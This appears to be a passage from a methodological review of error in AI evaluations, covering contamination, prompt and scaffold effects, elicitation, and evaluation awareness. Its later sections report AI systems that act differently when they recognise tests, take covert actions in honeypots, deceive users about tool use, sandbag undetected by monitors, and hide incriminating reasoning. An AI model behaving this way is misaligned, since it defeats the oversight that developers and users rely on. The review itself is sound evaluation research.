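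Song and colleagues propose an audit of contamination sensitivity. One copy of a model passes a question to a second copy, which must answer from that message alone. In the noisy version, several copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material before the second copy sees the combined result. If the benchmark is uncontaminated, the damaged messages shouldn't consistently lead to better answers than the full one, but for many models they sometimes did. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments triggered memories of the test.

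The result has other possible explanations. Several rewordings might clarify a question or restore something that the single message lost. The audit also used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The audit would be more convincing if it included a model that had never seen the benchmark, as the matched-set method does.

### Private, dated and renewed tests

Evaluators can also try to prevent leaks, for example by keeping the test private. In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme in which outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. It aims to reach hundreds of tests, but for now NIST warns in its *FAQs*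 against expecting models to perform similarly on new tasks.

Keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for outsiders to check them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use that benchmark in place of SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders could find these faults because the 731 tasks were public. In a private test, the same faults might have gone unnoticed for years.

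A private test can also leak when an evaluator sends it to a company's model over the internet. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, so they held back a few extra problems. They also promised to publish the full set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Delaying the release in this way allows outside checks once the test has served its purpose.

Another option is to use only material from after the model's training cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically builds questions from facts that changed after the cutoff and compares them with questions about older facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies a similar idea to search agents. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, agents solved many questions on the older BrowseComp test in a few steps, apparently by confirming what they remembered, but needed far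 more steps on LiveBrowseComp. The newer questions may also be harder, so the step counts alone don't measure the bias from remembered answers.

Dated tests are often small, as with the 110 programming tasks, and each new model makes them out of date. The cutoff may also be uncertain. When developers hadn't published a cutoff date, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release.

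Continual renewal solves the ageing problem by replacing items regularly, but scores from different versions are then no longer directly comparable. If a model scores 60% on the January items and a newer one scores 65% on the June items, the June items may just be easier. The evaluator can run some models on both versions to measure the change in difficulty, but the older items may have leaked by then, and the adjustment adds sampling error.

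### Leaked alignment tests

The measurements above all come from capability tests in mathematics, programming, medicine and general knowledge, so they don't measure how much leaks change the results of alignment tests. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and observed that researchers usually treat benchmark validity and alignment failures as separate subjects. Their survey connects the two but gives no combined estimate of any effect.

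For alignment tests, which often have no answer key, the leaked material is the scenario, along with papers and commentary that describe it and explain which behaviour counts as a failure. A model trained on that material might avoid the behaviour in the published scenario but not elsewhere, which would make the measured failure rate too low. It might also learn to imitate the failures described there, which would make the rate too high. A later section covers models that recognise a test during a run.

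An evaluator could adapt the matched-set method by writing new scenarios and comparing failure rates on the new and published sets, but it would be difficult to make the two sets equivalent. People can show that two sets of arithmetic problems are equally hard by solving them, but they have no similar way to check that two scenarios prompt misbehavior equally strongly. An older model that predates the published scenarios could serve as the unexposed model, though it may respond differently to the new scenarios for reasons unrelated to leaks. If a test has no such comparison, its error budget should give a range for contamination that allows for bias in either direction.

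## Measuring the effect of prompts, answer formats and scaffolds

Survey researchers measure the effect of question wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the respondents gets one wording and the other half gets another. The 45-point gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" came from such a comparison. Respondents normally hear only one version because they would remember their first answer when they heard the second. A language model keeps no memory between runs, so an evaluator can try every wording on every item.

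Prompts, answer formats and scaffolds affect the model while it is responding, so their effects count as measurement error. Researchers disagree widely about how large these effects are.

### Which prompts are equivalent

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing draws on survey research to define when two prompts are versions of the same test. They must keep the same task or rubric, benchmark content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Changing "Choose the correct answer" to "Select the right option" would meet these conditions, but removing the options or asking the model to reason step by step first would not.

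Other researchers use different rules for which prompt changes to test. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting, such as capitalization, the separators between fields or the numbering of options. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept any change that leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. These changes include paraphrases, typos, missing words and stray quotation marks.

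A question full of typos is harder to read even if its answer hasn't changed. An evaluator who wants the average score with clean instructions should leave typos out, while one estimating performance for real users should include them about as often as users make them.

### Crossing prompts with items

In the basic experiment, the evaluator runs every item with every prompt variant, preferably more than once. The evaluator reports the average score for each variant, the standard deviation of those averages, and the spread (the highest average minus the lowest).

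The spread between the highest and lowest averages tends to grow with the number of variants, even if the prompts have no effect. With 400 tasks and a within-item variance of 0.05, as in the earlier example, chance differences between runs give each variant's average a standard error of 1.1 points. The expected spread is therefore about 2.6 points with five variants, 3.4 with ten and 5.6 with 100. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is better for comparing studies.

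The evaluator should also report the item-by-prompt interaction, the extent to which different prompts suit different items. This can be large even when the prompts produce the same overall score. Suppose a model attempts 400 tasks with each of two prompts. It passes 180 tasks with both, 60 with only the first and 60 with only the second. The score is 60% with either prompt, but the result differs on 120 tasks. The pass/fail results have a variance of 0.24, and 0.075 of that, or 31%, comes from differences between the two prompts on the same task. Repeated runs would show how much of this is a real interaction and how much is chance.

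Prompts add the following variance to the final score:

$$\text{variance from prompts} = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{IP}^2}{nV}$$

Here $V$ is the number of variants, $n$ is the number of items, $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance of the variants' true averages, and $\sigma_{IP}^2$ is the interaction variance. Suppose the true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points and the interaction variance is 0.05. With one variant and 400 items, the first term contributes an error of 4 points and the second contributes 1.1 points. Using four variants halves both errors, but adding items reduces only the second.

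A non-significant difference between prompts doesn't prove that they are equivalent, because a small test can miss a real effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of law-school admission questions, therefore uses an equivalence test, which treats two prompting conditions as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction.

### Why the estimates disagree

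Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points across ten prompt layouts. The largest spread, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Romanou and colleagues tested newer models. For most open-weight models, they attributed about half the variance in pass/fail results to prompt changes. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, they attributed more than 25% to prompt changes.

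Other estimates of prompt effects are much smaller. In Messing's decompositions, prompt wording accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and prompt-related terms account for 2.7% on MMLU. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate teaching from classroom transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt together reliably explained only 15% of the error.

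**Model generation** accounts for part of the disagreement, because models answer more consistently on tasks they perform well on. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same questions in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, examples and temperature. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in how often a model gave the same answer in all 24. On film reviews, where every model scored at least 95%, the answers agreed for 81–94% of the items. A newer model may therefore answer consistently on an old benchmark but inconsistently on a hard one. The study included no closed models.

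Small models can still be very sensitive to where the instruction appears in a prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the text it applied to. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five small models on two short classification tests, but it did not fall consistently on two reasoning tests.

Measured sensitivity to prompts also depends on **the range of changes** tested. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the worst word-level change, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. An evaluator who tried only paraphrases would conclude that Claude was hardly sensitive to prompts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the corresponding drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

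**The scoring rule** can make a model look more sensitive to the prompt than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks. It compared a language-model judge with rigid scoring methods, such as matching the text or comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's average score across prompts was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. A judge wasn't always necessary, since mathematics scores were already stable under a program that recognised equivalent expressions.

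Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own software. Five models that had scored 71–90% on ARC-Challenge appeared to score 10–20% when asked to reason step by step, because the scorer looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or the start of its last line. Changing the scorer restored most of the lost accuracy. Such mistakes are a form of processing error, which a later section covers.

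The level of aggregation explains much of the remaining difference. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, and all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on 73% of questions, but on only 52% of those in GPQA-Diamond. Results changed on many individual questions while the averages hardly moved. Romanou and colleagues' measure counts every such change. They also ran each prompt only once, so their figures include chance differences between runs and are upper bounds on the effect of prompts.

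Messing's shares describe the variance of the average score, where averaging over many items has already removed most of the interaction. By contrast, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analysed the numerical scores that small, older models assign to the next word or word fragment. In almost every model, the prompt template explained more of the variation in these numerical scores than the question did, but a change in them doesn't always change the answer.

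An error budget should include the standard deviation of the average score across the prompts that the estimand covers. With paraphrased prompts and a judge, this was about 1 point or less on ARC-Challenge for most of the models that Hua and colleagues tested. Combining 1 point in quadrature with a sampling error of 2.4 points gives a total error of only 2.6 points. With small models, messy input or a rigid scorer, prompts could easily be the largest source of error.

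### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Changing the answer format breaks the conditions for equivalent prompts, so evaluators should study the effect of format separately. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, producing 4,400 responses. The table leaves out ten questions about AI, on which the formats differed by 1 point.

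| Benchmark | Desired behaviour | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Doesn't adopt the user's opinion to please them | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | Avoids social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU | Answers knowledge questions correctly | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

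The format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points and also changed the ranking of the models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6), while Opus scored highest in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

These gaps don't isolate the effect of the format, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language-model judge graded the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce the same pattern. The lower open-ended score on MMLU is evidence against leniency on every benchmark, but each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on some. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ responses found no lenient grading, though Gringras acknowledges that blind regrading by people would be a stronger check. If people regraded a sample from both formats by the same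 criteria, the evaluator could separate the effect of the format from that of the grading.

### How scaffolds changed safety scores

In the main study, Gringras tested six leading models as of February 2026 on the first three benchmarks in the table and on XSTest/OR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds:

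- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a text search and a notepad.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored evaluations. With direct prompting, 75.9% of responses were safe. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

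| Scaffold | All benchmarks (95% interval) | BBQ | Sycophancy | TruthfulQA | XSTest/OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −5.2 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | −7.6 | +2.1 | +4.1 | −0.5 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | −8.3 | +0.2 | −19.3 | +6.7 |

Overall, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were equivalent to direct prompting within the ±2-point margin Gringras had set beforehand. But the multi-agent result averages a large loss on BBQ with a gain on TruthfulQA. Only four of the 12 individual benchmark comparisons were equivalent within 2 points.

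Averaging over models hid even larger differences. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it lowered Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Part of the map-reduce loss came from the answer format. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options from the parts. Gringras restored the options on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, which recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The full loss applies to anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through this scaffold, but it is a poor estimate of the loss in a deployed assistant whose users rarely supply a list of options.

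The results also depend on the details of these scaffolds, including their internal instructions. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ items, a chain of four model calls with minimal instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The same chain with forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 22.0 points. In a small test on 50 items, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points, but a version from the LangChain software framework that shows the full question at every step lowered it by only 4.

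The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual results, the choice of model 1.5% and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Interactions between pairs of these factors explained another 3.9%, and the remaining 77.6% was mostly variation between responses to different items. Scaffolds can still reduce safety despite their small share of the variance. The overall safety rates for the four setups (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, compared with 0.19 for individual safe/unsafe results, so even a 7-point drop in one rate produces a tiny share. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups differed by 47.5 points.

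Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite safety score, which averages a model's results over all the benchmarks and scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean that models' composites differ only because the models consistently differ, and 0 would mean that the differences depend entirely on which benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator used. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is too wide to show whether the composite is worthless or very good, largely because the calculation covers only five models (Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results). Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rose to 0.58, but the interval still started at 0. Gringras concludes that a single composite shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

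Gringras had an unusual conflict of interest, having built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduced the overall map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points. The study also didn't cover scheming or dangerous capabilities, so the size of scaffold effects on those tests remains unknown. For agents that write code, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that changing a model's agent architecture can change which models appear most robust.

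### Elicitation as one-sided error

Changing the scaffold can raise or lower a model's score on an alignment test. A test of the most a skilled user could get from a model can only underestimate that maximum, and elicitation is the search for setups that reduce the error. Gringras notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning in elicitation.

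Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal, show how large the shortfall can be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and the other condensed long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

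ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports results from two setups. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
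| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second comes from ARC Prize's results as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the adapter.

GPT-6 Astra's two runs differed in reasoning effort as well as in harness, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Extra effort can't explain the adapter run's higher score, because the standard run already used the maximum setting. Extra spending can't explain it either, since the adapter run cost $19,000 and the standard run cost $26,000.

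The right score depends on the estimand. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The 70.3% is therefore a fair estimate of how GPT-6.2 Astra performs under those shared conditions, but it is 29.7 points too low as an estimate of the most the model can do on this benchmark.

Four choices commonly limit elicitation:

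- **Tools.** A model without a search engine or a way to run code may fail tasks that it could complete with them.
- **Attempts.** A best-of-ten success rate is relevant if the user can afford ten attempts and recognise a success.
- **Token budget.** A limit on the amount of text a model can produce may stop it before it finishes. ARC Prize's results typically rise with reasoning time and then level off. But a plateau shows only the limit of one setup, as GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% at maximum effort illustrates.
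- **Fine-tuning.** Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It belongs in the test if the users in question could do it themselves, as they can with an open-weight model.

The elicitation entry in the error budget is a range from zero upwards. The evaluator can't calculate the upper end, but it helps to report how much the score rose during the search for better prompts, formats and scaffolds, how much effort the search took, and whether the latest changes still raised the score. If the score rose from 40% to 65% and was still climbing when the money ran out, a reader should expect a large remaining shortfall.

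### Whether to average, report a range or search

The estimand determines how to handle the variation between setups.

| What the score should estimate | What to do | What to enter in the error budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance over a known mix of prompts or scaffolds | Sample setups from that mix and average the scores | The variance between setups, divided by the number sampled |
| Performance when several setups are plausible but their shares are unknown | Report the score for each setup, with the lowest and highest | The range, without treating its midpoint as the best estimate |
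| The most a skilled user could achieve | Search for the strongest setup and retest it on new tasks | A one-sided range for elicitation, with the retested score as a lower bound |

If a company has already fixed its prompt and scaffold, the evaluator should test that setup and doesn't need to average over others. For an alignment test meant to measure how badly a model could behave under pressure, the evaluator should search for the setup with the highest failure rate.

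An evaluator comparing models must also choose between measuring average and maximum performance. Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that suits one model may not suit another, so using the same prompt for every model doesn't cancel out the prompt's effect. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single prompt change altered the ranking of six open-weight models 63% of the time. To compare average performance, an evaluator should run every model on the same set of variants and average the differences. To compare maximum performance, the evaluator should search for each model's best variant separately, using the same search budget for each.

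## Checking whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested

People tend to under-report behavior that looks bad when they know someone is recording their answers. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. One way they reduce it is to let people answer questions about drug use privately on a computer instead of aloud to an interviewer. A language model can introduce a similar error if it behaves better or worse in a test than in ordinary use. Varying the prompt or scaffold won't expose this error if every version still looks like a test.

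Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. A model may recognise a test, say in its reasoning that it is in one, and act differently because of it, but any of these can happen without the next. Only the change in behaviour biases the score. ("Recognise" here means only that the model's outputs or internal activity distinguish tests from real use, not that it understands the difference as a person would.)

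### A simple model of the bias

Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its test runs. It misbehaves at rate $r_1$ in those runs and at rate $r_0$ in the others. Then:

$$\text{reported rate} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

The rate in deployment is about $r_0$, so the bias is $a(r_1 - r_0)$. If the test reports 1.0%, the model recognises 30% of runs and it never misbehaves in those, then $r_0$ is 1.0/0.7, or about 1.4%. This correction rests on five assumptions:

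- The model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If $r_1$ were 3%, $r_0$ would be only 0.14%, and the test would overstate the deployment rate sevenfold.
- The estimate of $a$ is right. If the model recognised 90% of runs, $r_0$ would be 10%.
- The recognised runs would otherwise have had the same misbehaviour rate as the rest. They may not, because the most extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise.
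- The test scenarios represent deployment, which is a question of coverage.
- The model rarely mistakes real use for a test. If it did so in 5% of real conversations, the deployment rate would be 1.36% instead of 1.43%.

The error can run in either direction because $r_1$ can be lower or higher than $r_0$. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Both effects could occur in the same test and partly cancel.

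### Measuring how often a model recognises a test

The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best score was 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of agents at work. These scores use the same scale as the earlier ones for contamination detectors, on which guessing scores 50%.

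Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 76% and 89%. They also found two sources of measurement error. Every model they checked rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the result depends on which model produced the "real" conversations. The questions that worked best for one model could also lower another model's score by up to 8 points.

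Some models seem to recognise only a prompt's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on prompts that varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some test items looked like casual chat. On these prompts, Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 68% to 51%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64% to 49%.

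*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a model that can classify a transcript when asked may not have made the distinction while it was answering. Li and colleagues therefore treat classification on request as giving an upper bound on awareness. Counting the runs in which a model says it is being tested gives a lower bound, because the model may recognise the test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found that the internal activity of six open models separated test prompts from real ones with scores above 70%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would contain one.

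The two bounds can be very far apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The third is metagaming, where a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
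|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Suppose a scheming test like these found misbehaviour in 1.0% of runs, and none in the runs where the model recognised the test. If the model recognised the test in 27% of runs ($a$ = 27%), the misbehaviour rate in the unrecognised runs ($r_0$) would be 1.4%. That rate would be 2.6% if $a$ were 62%, and 100% if $a$ were 99%. A higher $a$ is impossible, because too few unrecognised runs would remain to produce the 1.0% rate. The correction is therefore useful only when an evaluator has good reason to think that recognition is fairly rare.

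Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one of its own tests, a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often said it was in a test. Because the set contained many variants of only three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test in variants where it did not say so.

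### Measuring whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic used steering, which alters a model's internal activity, to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made the model more likely in some cases to misbehave in honeypots, which are scenarios designed to give it an opportunity to misbehave. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, concludes that awareness has already influenced alignment test results, citing work on Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

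Other results point to small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%. It also cites one by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic reports that stated awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models but that its effects on behaviour are modest so far.

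Models that recognise a test do not always behave well. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, describes Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model mentioned Apollo by name in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still took covert actions.

One way to check whether a model behaves differently in tests is to tell it whether it is in one. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The "graded" and "real" versions differ by only 1 percentage point, so most of the drop may come from adding any serious warning rather than from mentioning a test. Individual models varied more, and calling the situation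 hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points.

A better design measures recognition as well as behaviour. The evaluator runs two versions of the test, one with more signs that it is a test, and calls the reported misbehaviour rates $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$. Applying the simple model to both versions gives:

$$r_1 - r_0 = \frac{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}$$

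Suppose that removing artificial details lowers the share of runs in which the model recognises the test from 60% to 20%, and raises the misbehaviour rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. The difference between the misbehaviour rates with and without recognition, $r_1 - r_0$, is then −0.6/0.4, or −1.5 percentage points, which makes $r_0$ 1.9% and $r_1$ 0.4%. Even the more realistic version, at 1.6%, understates the deployment rate of 1.9%. Detecting a change from 1.0% to 1.6% with 80% probability would take about 5,600 independent runs of each version.

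This calculation assumes that the removed details affect behaviour only through recognition, but the results for "real" and "graded" prompts cast doubt on that. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, and it has worked in a case where the answer was known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) in tests but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment made it add fewer hints. But steering requires access to the model's internals and can impair the model. Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty responses when Heidari and colleagues steered it strongly.

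### Tests built from production conversations

An evaluator can also avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their method deployment simulation:

1. They sample de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. A language-model judge checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools.
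4. After release, the same judge checks the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. The other two measures of awareness were also low, at 0.007% and 0.076%.

The fourth step gives developers a check similar to the one pollsters get from election results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the new model's production data. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a crude forecast would correlate with the results, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the method with the assumption that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate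 than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was more accurate in eight.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. If the two had matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

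The forecast and outcome can agree even if both are wrong, because the same judge produced both figures. If it misses half of all deceptive replies, it will do so before and after release. The samples left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and the method tests only one reply at a time. A simulation can also miss very rare failures, as can any random sample of logs.

An unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When this simulator had the original records and a copy of the code, a judge did no better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones. Outside researchers can replace production data with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent production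 data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test. In a honeypot built into very difficult hacking problems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The results don't conflict, because the tests cover different situations, but a reader who saw only the honeypot result might think Astra no longer misbehaves.

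A result of zero failures is also weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the runs as tests. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. If a model recognised that share of 300 runs and misbehaved in none, only about 177 runs would be informative about deployment, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.7%. If the model recognised every run, the results would not set any upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

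### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it contributes | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic scenarios | Lowers $a$ | Whether the model recognises fewer tests or just mentions them less |
| Production-based tests | Brings $a$ close to its level in real use | Rare failures, new kinds of use and long tasks with tools |
| Raising or lowering recognition | Estimates $r_1 - r_0$ | Whether the change affected behaviour in some other way |
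| Monitoring after release | Measures the deployment rate itself | Failures that the monitor misses |

Before release, production-based tests are the best of these methods for checking for ordinary misbehaviour in a product that already has users. They are a poor choice for rare but severe failures, for which OpenAI still considers traditional tests better. Monitoring comes too late to inform the release decision, and it often depends on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Counts of how often a model says it is being tested may become less reliable for the same reason.

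### Deliberate underperformance

In capability tests, a model might score lower than it could because a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as restrictions on its release. Researchers call this sandbagging. An evaluator can't distinguish sandbagging from weak elicitation using the score alone, so the one-sided range for elicitation should cover both unless a separate experiment isolates the effect of sandbagging.

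Most of the evidence concerns models that researchers told to underperform. Astra, for example, could underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. This shows that monitoring could miss underperformance, but not how often models underperform without being told to. An evaluator can look for underperformance by checking whether scores change when the stated consequences of the test change, or jump after a little extra training on similar tasks. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Li and colleagues note that some models have cheated by exploiting the knowledge that a task was a test.

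### The "Lessons from a Chimp" criticism

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, questions whether scheming tests measure a tendency at all. It compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. That work collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

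Critics of research on AI scheming make four objections. First, they say the field relies on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a test meant to block bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Second, they say the controls are weak. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking, although they could have been mistakes. Third, many studies lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and use scenarios that lead the model towards the bad outcome. In one blackmail experiment, the story closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. Fourth, the critics object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" without evidence of such mental states.

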